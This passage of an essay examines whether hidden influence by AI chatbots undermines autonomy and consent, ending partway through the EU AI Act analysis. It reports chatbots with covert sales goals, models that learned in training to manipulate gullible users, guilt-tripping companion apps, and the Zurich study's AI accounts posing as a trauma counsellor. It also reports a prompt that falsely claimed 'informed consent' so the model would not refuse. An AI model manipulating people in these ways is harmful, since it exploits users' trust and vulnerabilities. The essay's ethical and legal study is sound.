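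Robert Noggle, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation, proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to give people faulty mental states: false beliefs, emotions that don't fit the situation, or attention that dwells on something that matters little to the choice. In 2025 he extended this into the "Mistake Account", which also covers pressure, because someone who gives in to nagging against their better judgement is making a mistake even if all their beliefs are true.

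Sunstein (2016), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calls an influence manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect and deliberate.

Three cases show the differences. The first, which Klenk takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, is an open guilt appeal. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father thinks is dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear", and she feels so guilty that she cancels. In the second, a shop plays slow music to make customers linger, and one of them buys more without noticing it. In the third, a chatbot recommends a fitness tracker because its operator earns a commission. It hides this, but everything it tells the user is true and relevant.

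Akbulut and colleagues gave a chatbot a covert goal but told it not to deceive anyone, making it the closest real chatbot to the last case. It still used manipulative tactics in some replies, so the imaginary chatbot is a cleaner test.

| Manipulation is... | Guilt appeal | Shop music | True facts, hidden goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Yes, unless customers could easily notice it | Yes |
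| Careless influence | Yes, unless the father wants to show Janice a reason | Yes | Yes, unless the operator chose the facts to inform |
| Causing a faulty mental state | Yes, if the guilt is excessive | Only if it causes a mistake | Only if the user trusts the advice too much |
| Engaging reflection too little | Probably | Yes | Probably not |

The guilt appeal is a problem for the hidden-influence account, because many people would call it a textbook case of manipulation. Susser and colleagues accept that their account doesn't count it as one. If Janice can't resist the appeal, they would call it coercion, and if she can but doesn't, they would say a bad reason persuaded her. But this leaves out cases in between, since a lonely user may find a companion app's plea not to leave very hard to resist, though not impossible.

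Klenk has another objection to Susser and colleagues' account. Suppose a car salesman appeals to a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it. If manipulation has to be hidden, the salesman's appeal no longer counts as manipulation once the buyer notices it, and buyers who don't notice may seem partly to blame. This objection seems less serious, because Susser and colleagues treat manipulation, like deception, as something that has to succeed, and they can still condemn the salesman for a manipulative practice that failed.

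Klenk's account depends heavily on the manipulator's state of mind. Two operators could have their chatbots send the same facts about the tracker, one to inform people and the other because those facts sell. On this account, only the second operator would be manipulating its customers, although both operators' customers have the same experience. The account also covers much ordinary selling. Klenk accepts this and replies that manipulation isn't always wrong, but then calling the shop music manipulative doesn't establish whether the customer has lost anything.

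Noggle's account has difficulty defining what counts as faulty. His 1996 version used the influencer's own standards. Janice's father sincerely thinks she ought to feel guilty, so by those standards he isn't manipulating her. Barnhill avoids this problem by using objective standards, but then someone has to decide how much guilt a trip to New York warrants. The music example is even harder to judge, because feeling relaxed isn't an error, and buying a nicer bottle of wine usually isn't either.

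The chatbot case is difficult for Sunstein's definition. The user may reflect a good deal, thinking carefully about battery life and price, yet lack the one fact that would have sent them elsewhere for a second opinion. The word "sufficiently" in the definition is also a problem. Sunstein allows that manipulating a kidnapper could be justified. Susser and colleagues reply that, if so, the trick presumably engaged the kidnapper's reflection as much as it should have, so by Sunstein's definition it wasn't manipulation.

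Sunstein doesn't define manipulation as hidden influence because he finds it hard to say what would have to be visible. For example, a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets doesn't explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues answer that smokers can roughly guess why the pictures are there. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the pictures to make people drink instead of smoke.

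Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book is described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks no definition of manipulation will work. He holds that an influence is more manipulative the more it resembles operating a machine, and he denies that manipulation is even typically bad. De Marco and Davies, in *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, present a debate between Noggle and Cohen and promise commentaries by four other authors in March 2027.

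Fortunately, it is possible to ask whether hidden influence reduces autonomy without first agreeing on which hidden influences to call manipulation.

### The argument from hiddenness

The case that it does can be put in three steps:

1. To govern themselves, people have to be able to assess what moves them to act.
2. People can't assess an influence that is hidden from them.
3. So hidden influence reduces their self-government.

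Step 1 is plausible, but its plausibility depends on how much assessment it requires. If people had to assess everything that moves them, nobody would be autonomous. Susser and colleagues require much less, since they think autonomous people can usually give some reasons for what they did and stand behind those reasons. The person who bought the tracker can do this. They wanted a long battery life, the tracker has one, and they would probably give the same reason after learning about the commission.

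So step 1 has to be demanding enough to count the chatbot's influence as a loss of autonomy, but not so demanding that it counts the influences of ordinary life too. Perhaps autonomy requires only that people be able to assess the influences they would want to take into account. Most buyers would want to know that their adviser earns a commission, but few would care about the colour of the web page. This would explain how the chatbot could reduce a user's autonomy even though everything it told them was true.

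Step 2 is true of the music but only partly true of the chatbot. The user can't assess the chatbot's motive, but can check its claims about the tracker. How much hidden influence reduces autonomy therefore depends on what is hidden. Concealing a commission on the best product does little damage, but leaving out a better and cheaper rival does much more, because the user can't weigh an option they have never heard of.

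Sarah Buss, another philosopher discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rejects the conclusion that manipulation takes away autonomy. She points out that manipulators don't take away people's choices and usually depend on people making them. She also thinks autonomous people wouldn't always object to manipulation, since courtship often involves a good deal of it. The buyer did make a choice, but a person can choose every step and still lose some control over the outcome, as when someone follows a false map to the wrong town.

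### Unseen causes and aimed influence

A more serious objection is that people don't see most of the causes of their choices. Hunger, the weather and upbringing all affect what people choose, and people often misreport why they did something even when nobody is trying to influence them. If unseen causes take away autonomy, people have little of it even without chatbots.

The usual reply is that manipulation is different because someone aims it at a weakness for their own purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the analogy of Jones, who is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he can't help bumping into people. He deliberately bumps a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse him.

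The analogy shows that Jones did something wrong, but not that his rival is worse off than someone who falls out of the same door after an accidental bump, since both miss the interview. Likewise, a customer who buys more because of slow music seems to have the same control over the purchase whether the manager chose the music to raise sales or simply likes slow jazz. For a single choice, the reply explains why deliberate influence is wrong but not why it takes away more autonomy than an accident would.

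The case that aimed influence reduces autonomy more than accidental influence is stronger when the influence continues. Accidental influences tend to push people in different directions, and people can learn to correct for some of them, for example by not shopping when they're hungry. Influence aimed at a goal keeps pushing the same way, and whoever is behind it can change the method when it stops working. The adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues built steered people in this way towards one of two equally rewarded squares over many small choices. Someone whose choices lean towards another party's goal for years has less control over their own life, even if each choice looks reasonable.

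On some views of autonomy, being subject to another person's will is a loss whatever its effects. The reply then works even for a single choice, but only for people who already hold such a view.

It's also unclear whether the chatbot with true facts exploits a weakness, because trusting an adviser who seems impartial is normally sensible. Xu and colleagues suggest thinking of vulnerability as a feature of situations rather than a fixed trait of certain people. In one situation they describe, a person hands important decisions to a system or has them "shaped unawares". Anyone who asks a chatbot to choose for them could be in this position. This view extends the reply to the chatbot, but it also treats everyone who relies on advice as vulnerable.

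Hidden influence may also be wrong for reasons other than a loss of autonomy. Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators leave people's ability to reason intact and exploit it for their own ends, which treats people as tools. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) adds that people tend to be worse off when outsiders' choices replace theirs, because they usually know more about their own lives than outsiders do. Both arguments can apply even if the shop's customer lost little autonomy in choosing one bottle of wine.

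### Nudges that adapt to each person

The legal scholar Karen Yeung uses the term "hypernudging" for influence that adapts to each person. A cafeteria manager who puts fruit at eye level arranges the food the same way for everyone, whereas a website can show each visitor a different arrangement, record what they do, and change the arrangement in response. It can also use patterns from millions of other people to act on a tendency the visitor has never noticed in themselves.

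Anyone in a cafeteria queue can see where the fruit is, and regular customers can work out why it is there. Visitors to an adaptive website each see their own version and have little to compare it with. If a visitor learns to ignore countdown timers, the site can try messages about what other customers bought, so learning to resist one tactic isn't enough to protect them.

Susser and colleagues apply their account to Uber, which sent drivers notifications about earnings goals to keep them driving. They don't think this was manipulation, because the pressure was neither hidden nor closely targeted. But they would worry if a company secretly timed such messages to when a driver's bills were due. The driver would see the same notification but couldn't know why it had come that day.

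Yeung's argument is about what adaptive systems can do. Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalisation added very little in their experiments, but they tested only single conversations, and an adaptive system should gain most from repeated conversations with the same person.

Adaptation isn't harmful in itself. An exercise app that learns to send reminders in the evening, because the user ignores them in the morning, helps the user do something they have chosen to do. The same ability threatens autonomy when the system adapts towards a goal the user doesn't share.

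### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

Chatbots that learn to manipulate by accident are a problem for the view that manipulation differs from the weather's influence because it serves someone's purpose. The models trained by Williams and colleagues learned to single out gullible users, though nobody wanted them to. Susser and colleagues count influence as manipulation only if the manipulator intends it to be hidden, which seems to exclude such models unless a model can have intentions.

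The ethicist Marcello Ienca also made intention a requirement in a 2023 review of AI and manipulation. He defined digital manipulation as influence that someone designed to bypass reason and benefit one side at the user's expense. This definition fits an operator who writes a hidden goal into a system prompt, but it fits poorly when a developer only wanted satisfied users and the model learned to manipulate them during training.

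In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues try to describe a system's intentions without assuming that it has a mind. They begin with incentives. Suppose a recommender system shows a user one post at a time. At each step t, the user is in some state sₜ, which includes their mood and tastes, and the system receives a reward rₜ, for instance when they click. If training maximises

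r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

over T steps, then the system can score higher by changing the user's later states so that they click more readily. It has an incentive to influence the user, because one route from its actions to its reward runs through the user's state of mind. A system that cared only about the next click would have much less to gain from this.

A system may have an incentive and never act on it, perhaps because training stopped too early. Carroll and colleagues therefore define intent separately. They say a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. In one of the several more precise versions they describe, a system intends an action if it took the action, had alternatives, and expected none of them to serve its objective better.

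Another approach is to ask whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. For example, researchers could train a companion chatbot in a simulation where guilt appeals make users leave sooner. If it stops using them, that suggests it had been using them to keep people talking. If it continues, it may only have been imitating dialogue from its training text. The first definition is harder to apply because researchers can't easily read a language model's objective or its picture of the world.

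This kind of intent is enough to distinguish chatbots from the weather, which affects whether people buy umbrellas but doesn't change in response to whether they do. Influence that comes from training on user approval is aimed at an effect even if nobody had that effect in mind, and it can be as persistent as planned influence.

On Klenk's account, manipulation requires carelessness but not a wish to mislead. In 2021 Klenk suggested that machines may be unable to influence people without manipulating them, because most AI systems can't understand causes, let alone reasons. Today's chatbots, however, can set out the reasons for and against a purchase quite well. Klenk's definition also requires the manipulator to have an aim. A system with no aims would be neither careful nor careless, so the carelessness would have to be its developer's. A developer who rewards approval without checking how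 the model gets it may well be careless in this way.

From the user's side, intention matters less than these definitions suggest. A gambler who receives a warm message encouraging another bet is no better able to assess what produced it if nobody planned it. Intention matters more when we are deciding whom to blame.

### Whether the person would accept the influence on learning of it

In the philosopher John Christman's account of autonomy, whether a belief or desire is a person's own depends on how they would view its history, not just on whether they approve of it now. Roughly, it is their own if they would not reject it, or feel alienated from it, after reflecting on how they came to have it. That reflection must also be free of distortion.

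This test works well for some of the earlier cases. Many customers would not mind if they learned about the shop's music. The person who bought the tracker could look up the facts again and might well keep it. But the users who later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted seem to have felt something close to what Christman means by alienation.

Salvi and colleagues ran something like this test when they told people which books the chatbot had been promoting, and most of those who had wanted their book apparently still wanted it. That doesn't show they approved of how the chatbot sold it, since a person can resent a sales technique and still want to read the book.

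The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class, which then improves the student's ability to reflect and opens up new careers. Even if the student is later delighted with the result, honest persuasion would still have been better, and the student's gratitude doesn't show that they chose the class autonomously at the time.

The test fails more seriously when the influence has changed the standards the person uses to judge it. Suppose a companion chatbot spends a year persuading a user that friends are unreliable and that anything that feels comforting is good for them. When someone shows the user exactly how this happened, the user replies that the chatbot was right and was patient in making them see it. The user passes the test because they are judging the influence by standards it gave them.

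Christman's requirement that nothing distort a person's reflection is meant for cases of hidden influence. But to apply it, we must already know which influences distort reflection and which improve it, and that is most of what we were supposed to learn from his test.

We could instead ask whether the person would have accepted the influence by the standards they held beforehand. The user from a year ago might well have been horrified. But this test would also rule out legitimate influence, because people sometimes change their standards for good reasons. Someone who grew up with a prejudice and lost it after years of patient argument might once have been just as horrified by the person they would become.

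People can also reject an influence for poor reasons. Someone who learns that a company paid for the advice they followed may, from embarrassment or anger, reject the sound arguments along with the bad ones. Still, rejection is usually better evidence than approval. An influence strong enough to change a person's standards tends to make them approve of it, so someone who rejects it has kept at least some of their own judgement.

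In practice, few people can take the test, because it requires an accurate account of how the belief arose, and often neither the user nor the developer can give one.

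## Whether a user can consent to influence they cannot see

A company accused of hidden influence might reply that its users agreed to it by accepting the terms of service. If they did agree, the influence may be permissible even if it reduces their autonomy, because people can consent to things that would otherwise wrong them, such as surgery. Asking users beforehand also has an advantage over asking for their approval afterwards, because the influence hasn't yet had a chance to change their standards.

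### What makes consent valid

Much of the thinking about consent comes from medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* says the term is shorthand for consent that is informed, voluntary and given by someone able to make the decision.

To be informed, people need to understand the relevant facts, so somebody usually has to disclose them. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that competent people who agree freely still haven't validly consented unless they understand what they are authorising. But Bromwich and Millum (2013) think consent can be valid even when the person doesn't understand everything the other side ought to disclose.

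People also consent to an act under a particular description. A man who lets a doctor touch him as part of a cancer examination hasn't agreed to the same touch for any other purpose.

Suppose someone taps "I agree" on a companion app's terms. Most adults have the capacity to make this decision, although someone experiencing a delusion may not. The choice is usually voluntary too, because the user can choose another app or none. It is less clearly voluntary if the company changes its terms a year later and the user has to accept them or lose a companion they have come to love.

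The bigger problem is that users may not know what they are agreeing to. Few people read terms of service, and the terms may not mention the goal in a system prompt. Medicine has three standards for what a doctor must disclose: what doctors conventionally mention, what a reasonable patient would want to know, or what this particular patient would want to know. If no AI company mentioned hidden goals, they would all meet the first standard. But a reasonable user would want to know that a chatbot offering comfort has been instructed to keep them talking. A recovering gambler would want to know that a chatbot promotes betting offers, even if most users wouldn't care.

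*Online consent* (Chomanski and Lauwaert, 2023) argues that the consent people ordinarily give to privacy policies is largely unproblematic. Patients generally have a right to refuse medical information, and the paper extends this right to internet users. This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody reads the terms, but people can decline information only if someone offers it. A user who skips terms that never mention the hidden goal therefore hasn't waived the right to know about it.

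Frischmann and Rajtmajer's *Defending Consent in Privacy Law* would ask much more of companies, which would have to produce reliable evidence that people understand the consequential terms, for example by testing them as online training courses do. Taking a test before using every app would be tiresome, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that consent needs to be more robust when an intervention is riskier and when the person carrying it out has a greater conflict of interest and less supervision. Accepting the terms may be enough for a chatbot that recommends batteries, but it seems inadequate for a companion app that profits from its users' attachment and talks to them alone for months.

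### Consent without knowing the mechanism

Better terms might not solve the problem, because nobody could write down everything a chatbot will do to a user's mind. The argument that this makes consent impossible has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To consent validly to an influence, people have to understand it in the respects that matter.
2. If its mechanism is hidden, they don't understand how it will work on them.
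3. How it will work on them is one of the respects that matter.
4. So nobody can validly consent to an influence whose mechanism is hidden.

Premise 1 is widely accepted, although people disagree about what matters. Premise 2 is nearly true by definition, though people may know part of a mechanism. For example, someone might expect flattery from a chatbot without knowing when it will come or why it works on them.

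Premise 3 is much harder to defend, because medicine has clear counterexamples. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still don't fully understand how these drugs cause unconsciousness. Hardly anyone thinks this makes patients' consent invalid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people are even thought able to consent to a treatment whose side effects are still unknown because research on it is at an early stage.

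Premise 3 is therefore false as it stands, but patients who consent to an anaesthetic still know its aim (surgery without pain), what kind of intervention it is (a drug that makes them unconscious) and its likely effects, including the main risks. If the anaesthetist were secretly using the operation to test a new drug for a manufacturer, the patient's consent wouldn't cover the test, even if the patient were a professor of pharmacology. So to consent to an influence, people seem to need to know its aim, kind and likely effects, but not its inner workings, such as the computation inside a language model.

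In medicine, the doctor also usually shares the patient's ignorance. An anaesthetist isn't keeping the mechanism from the patient, whereas an operator who gives an AI system a hidden goal knows what that goal is. A developer whose model learned to manipulate people during training is harder to judge, because the developer may not know. But ignorance is a poor excuse if the developer never checked how its model treats vulnerable users, just as it would be for a drug company that skipped its trials and so didn't know about the side effects.

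Companies can't easily disclose a chatbot's likely effects, because most experiments on chatbots measure a single conversation. A company offering a lifelong AI companion could tell users little about what years of use would do to them. Users may still be able to consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which people can validly consent to something they understand poorly, provided they know they understand it poorly and still prefer to go ahead. On that view, the company would have to tell users how little is known about the long-term effects.

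### Influence on the power to refuse

Manipulation also differs from most medicine in that it may impair the judgement a person would use to notice a problem and stop. Someone whose blood-pressure pills make them dizzy can still notice the dizziness and stop taking them.

Patients and research participants can usually withdraw their consent at any time. A companion app that tries to make users feel guilty when they say goodbye puts pressure on them just as they try to withdraw. Xu and colleagues describe a less obvious problem, in which a user who has gradually handed over their judgement to a system "may be entirely satisfied with the arrangement". They conclude that apparent consent isn't evidence of autonomy, and that disclosure alone can't solve the problem.

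However, some medical treatments also affect judgement. Sedatives cloud it, and an anaesthetised patient can't withdraw consent at all. Medicine relies on safeguards that don't depend on the patient's judgement at the time. The anaesthetist has no interest in keeping the patient asleep, colleagues are present, and the drug wears off. A chatbot could have similar safeguards, such as a fixed end date or a cancel button that works without further conversation. So people may be able to consent to an influence on their judgement if they know about the effect beforehand and have a way out that the influence can't block.

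De Marco and Douglas argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that people can sometimes resist a nudge that isn't transparent. For example, a shopper with a fixed list may be unaffected by a shop's slow music without noticing it. But the shopper hasn't agreed to the music's influence, so being able to resist a hidden influence makes the lack of consent less harmful but isn't a substitute for consent.

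This leaves the narrower argument that consent to a hidden influence is invalid if the person doesn't know its aim, its kind or its serious likely effects, or if the influence leaves them no effective way to withdraw.

### Three agreements with a chatbot

The table shows what three users know and whether the gaps in their knowledge affect their consent. The first asks an app to use any tactic that helps them quit smoking. The second uses a companion app that says only that its replies are "personalised", although its goal is to keep them talking. The third uses a bank's chatbot that says it is there to sell insurance but not how it will try to do so.

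| What could be hidden | Quitting smoking | "Personalised" replies | Selling insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attempt to influence | Known | Hidden, and matters | Known |
| The goal | Known and chosen by the user | Hidden, and matters most | Known |
| The tactic | Hidden, but matters only at the extremes | Hidden, and matters | Hidden, and matters most |
| What the system has inferred | Matters if the user would want it left alone | Matters if used to find a weakness | Matters if used to find a weakness |
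| The computation | Doesn't matter | Doesn't matter | Doesn't matter |

The smoker has given the app very general permission. Bioethicists usually disapprove of general consent to whatever a doctor thinks best, but such consent is easier to accept when the person can take back control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most people would condemn a clinician who mocked a patient's smell to shame them into quitting smoking. The objection is much weaker when the patient has asked for that kind of pressure.

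Even consent to "any tactic" has limits. Suppose the app worked out from old messages that the smoker's father had died of lung cancer, and wrote to the smoker in the father's voice. Many smokers would say they had never agreed to that. The app could avoid this by listing the kinds of tactic it might use and letting the smoker rule some out. It could then use the others without announcing each one, since an announcement might spoil the effect.

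Withdrawing consent is also difficult. If the smoker types "stop, I've changed my mind", the message could reflect a considered decision or the craving they wanted help with. They could agree beforehand that cancelling takes effect after 24 hours. People can freely bind their future selves, as they do when they sign advance directives about medical care. But they may be unable to sign away some rights, such as the right to leave a clinical trial. A day's delay seems reasonable, but an agreement that the smoker can never leave doesn't.

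"Personalised" is a poor description of what the companion app does, because it covers both fitting advice to a person and working out which fear will keep them from logging off. A user who accepts personalised replies has probably agreed to relevant advice, but not to the exploitation of their loneliness. Showing them everything the app has inferred about them wouldn't be enough for consent, because they still wouldn't know what the inferences were for. The word might be adequate if the app's only goal were to give good advice.

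The bank's customer knows the goal, and by continuing the conversation arguably agrees to ordinary salesmanship, including enthusiasm and a flattering account of the product. They haven't agreed to let the chatbot play on a fear that they are failing their children. Unknown tactics are also riskier for this customer because, unlike the smoker, they didn't choose the goal. They therefore need to know more than the smoker does about the kinds of tactic the chatbot will use, but the index-fund experiment suggests that telling them may not help much.

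### Facebook's experiment on emotions

Researchers have to answer these questions whenever an experiment would fail if participants knew everything about it. In January 2012, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) tested whether emotions spread through Facebook by altering what 689,003 people saw in their News Feeds for a week. For some people, software left out some of their friends' posts that contained positive words, and for others it left out some that contained negative words. For control groups, it left out a similar share of posts at random.

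When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand. The share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Seeing fewer negative posts had a similarly small effect in the opposite direction. The researchers concluded that people had caught their friends' emotions without being aware of it. But they counted words and didn't measure feelings, so people may just have matched the tone of what they read.

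The researchers claimed that participants had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, critics objected mainly that participants had given no other consent and that the study had no meaningful outside ethical review. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, had decided its review board wasn't responsible because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes.

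In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Verma, wrote that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the US rules on research with human participants. Verma was still concerned that its practices might not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out. Facebook and the lead author both apologised, and the backlash had surprised them, according to *Unexpected expectations* (Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler, 2019).

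The critics seem right about consent, because agreeing to a company's data-use policy isn't agreeing to let the company try to change one's mood. The tiny average effect suggests that the experiment did little harm, although an average can't show whether the experiment harmed a few people who were already depressed.

The Petrie-Flom Center's *Informed consent in social media research* (2014) agrees that the study didn't meet the existing requirements for consent, but points out that companies have an incentive to keep such research secret. A company that experiments on users to make more money and hides the results receives less scrutiny than one that publishes its findings, even though the secret experiments are probably riskier for users and less useful to society. The same incentive applies to a company that tests which chatbot replies keep people talking.

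### The University of Zurich's covert comments

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to commenters who change their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI-run accounts to post more than 1,500 comments there.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' draft report, says the system generated 16 replies to each opinion, used a model to pick the best, and posted it after a delay. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content. For some posts, another model first read the author's last 100 posts and comments to infer their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.

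The personalised comments earned a delta 18% of the time and generic ones 17%, so profiling people without their permission added almost nothing. Comments by ordinary users earned one 3% of the time, but this comparison is weaker than it looks because the researchers left out posts that were later deleted, which reduced the sample from 1,061 posts to 478. They reported that no user had said they suspected AI wrote the comments.

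In *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of the released comments. In 43% of them, the account claimed an identity, such as a profession or a personal experience. Accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

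404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the researchers' prompt for profiling users, which falsely stated that the users "have provided informed consent". The researchers presumably wrote this to stop the model from refusing. It shows that a model's tendency to refuse when users haven't consented is a weak protection if the model can't check what an operator tells it.

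The researchers argued that disclosure "would have rendered the study unfeasible", that the subject was important, and that people on the forum ask for arguments against their views. The last point is serious, because these people had consented to an attempt to change their minds. But the forum banned AI-generated comments, so its members had reason to expect replies from people. Someone who reconsiders their view because a trauma counsellor disagrees with it is relying on the counsellor's experience, and in this study the counsellor did not exist. Like the bank's customer, the forum's members knew the goal but hadn't agreed to the tactic.

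The forum's moderators wrote that people don't come there "to discuss their views with AI or to be experimented upon", according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). Casey Fiesler, an information scientist quoted by Retraction Watch, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University worried that members would stop trusting that they were talking to people. Individual consent wouldn't fully answer this objection, because members could lose that trust even if everyone who received an AI comment had agreed to it.

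The university's ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice wasn't binding. After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but maintained that the risks were minimal. The researchers apologised. They also promised not to publish the results or use the data again, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

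Asking permission for each comment might have ruined the experiment. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article, drawing on the ethicist Sissela Bok, suggested that researchers who can't reveal a particular deception can still ask people to accept that type of deception. The members might well have refused, which is a reason to ask them.

### Deceiving people with their general agreement

Many approved studies take roughly this approach. In the eight-week experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, people learned before joining that they might encounter persuasive information, but not that their chatbot might covertly argue against their views. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI, just as on ChangeMyView, but unlike the users there, they had agreed to take part in a study.

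Researchers who have deceived participants usually debrief them by explaining afterwards what really happened. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes a study that hid a chatbot's conversational strategies, revealed them in stages during an interview, and then let participants withdraw their data. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers sometimes showed participants a reply they had rejected as if it were the one they had chosen. None of the 50 participants asked to withdraw their data after the debriefing. This is only weak evidence that they approved, because the deception was trivial and withdrawing takes some effort.

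The best evidence on whether debriefing can undo an influence comes from *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and some then talked to a version of GPT-4o that argued for it and was free to lie. In the first experiment, their belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then told them that the model had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending about 6 points below where it had started.

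So a thorough correction can reverse a false belief, at least for a while, though some people may have lowered their ratings because they now knew what the researchers considered true. The first conversation had also raised people's trust in AI and their belief in conspiracies it hadn't discussed.

The debriefing also didn't return people to their original opinions. One participant in a later experiment began 49% confident that the government uses chemtrails to control behaviour, rose to 99% after the conversation, and fell to 10% after the debriefing. This is a good result because the theory is false. A similar shift would be less clearly good on abortion or whether to leave a partner, because the researchers couldn't claim to know the right answer and the debriefing might just be a second influence.

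Even a perfect debriefing can't change whether someone agreed beforehand. It can correct false beliefs, return control over data and let people object. Those who learn the truth may forgive the researchers, but forgiving them is different from having given them permission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some bioethicists accept certain forms of deceptive research, while Bok condemns it. Debriefing seems most defensible when people have agreed in general to some concealment and the stakes are low, because it then completes their partial consent.

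The Zurich researchers also planned to tell the forum afterwards, and contacted its moderators in March 2025. The moderators informed members in late April, up to five months after the AI had replied to some of them. By then, a public notice could do little for someone who had been persuaded by an AI posing as a trauma counsellor and no longer visited the forum.

Companies could debrief their users too, by telling them which conversations had a hidden goal and correcting what the chatbot got wrong. An operator can do this if it wrote the goal into a system prompt and kept the transcripts. If the model learned its tactics in training, the developer may not know whom to debrief or what to tell them.

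## What the law forbids and what has to be proved

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the law that deals most directly with hidden influence by AI. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use certain techniques to distort people's behaviour in harmful ways, and Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of certain groups. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Companies that break them risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

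The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explain how the Commission interprets each part of the bans. The guidelines aren't binding, so a court could disagree. They recommend a narrow reading, partly because the fines are high.

Suppose a savings company's chatbot helps customers decide where to put their money. The company earns more when customers buy a high-risk fund, and the system prompt tells the chatbot to steer them towards it without mentioning this. Has the company broken the law?

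### The savings chatbot and Article 5(1)(a)

The system has to be on the market or in use, which is easy to show for a chatbot with customers. The ban applies to providers, who put a system on the market, and to businesses that use one, so it covers the savings company even if another company built the chatbot. Scientific research into manipulation is exempt, but data protection law and research ethics still apply.

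The ban also applies only if the chatbot uses a technique that is subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. Subliminal techniques work outside a person's awareness, such as an image shown too briefly to notice. The European Commission includes misdirection among them, where drawing attention to one thing makes people miss another. A chatbot that talks at length about a fund's returns to keep the saver from asking about its losses might qualify.

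Manipulative techniques typically exploit biases, psychological vulnerabilities or circumstances. A technique can count as "purposefully" manipulative even if nobody planned it. The Commission's examples include a system that learns to manipulate people because this earns reward in training on human feedback, as the models trained by Williams and colleagues did with simulated users. The Commission makes an exception for manipulation that is "merely incidental", provided that the company took appropriate precautions against significant harm. A developer that had run only standard sycophancy tests might rely on this exception, but it would have to explain why those tests were enough, given the evidence that they can miss a model that targets 2% of its users.

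Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. A chatbot that tells savers nothing false may still be using one, because the EU's highest court has held in consumer cases that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts a decision.

According to the Commission, the ban covers techniques that people notice but can't control or resist, as well as hidden ones. On this point the Act is closer to philosophers such as Klenk, who think manipulation can happen in the open, than to Susser and colleagues. A companion app's guilt appeal could therefore count as a manipulative technique even though the user can read every word of it.

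The savings company would probably reply that its chatbot is just good at selling. Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, partly supports this, since common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising don't in themselves count as harmful manipulation. However, the European Commission describes lawful persuasion as open about the system's objectives, accurate, and helpful to people in judging the information for themselves. The chatbot isn't open about its objectives, because its instruction is hidden.

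### Changed decisions and impaired decisions

The technique must distort people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", and that impairment must cause them to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.

An experiment can show that the chatbot changed customers' decisions. If the company randomly gave some customers a neutral chatbot and a larger share of the rest bought the risky fund, the hidden goal caused the difference. The impairment is harder to show, because good arguments also change decisions. Unlike the worse fund in the index-fund experiment, a high-risk fund may well suit someone who won't need the money for 30 years, and an honest adviser might recommend it.

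An authority could avoid this problem by testing what customers understood. Suppose the fund could lose 40% in a bad year. If customers of the neutral chatbot knew this and customers of the other chatbot thought the worst loss was 5%, that would be good evidence of impairment. The European Commission says an informed decision requires understanding the options, their risks and benefits, and how the system may affect one's behaviour. Hardly any chatbot user understands the last of these, so the word "appreciably" has to distinguish prohibited impairment from this common lack of understanding.

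The Commission thinks an authority can act before people make bad decisions if the system is likely to impair those decisions, judged on the circumstances and the available science. But the Act refers to "causing" people to take a decision, so a court might want stronger evidence than the Commission's guidelines suggest.

### Significant harm

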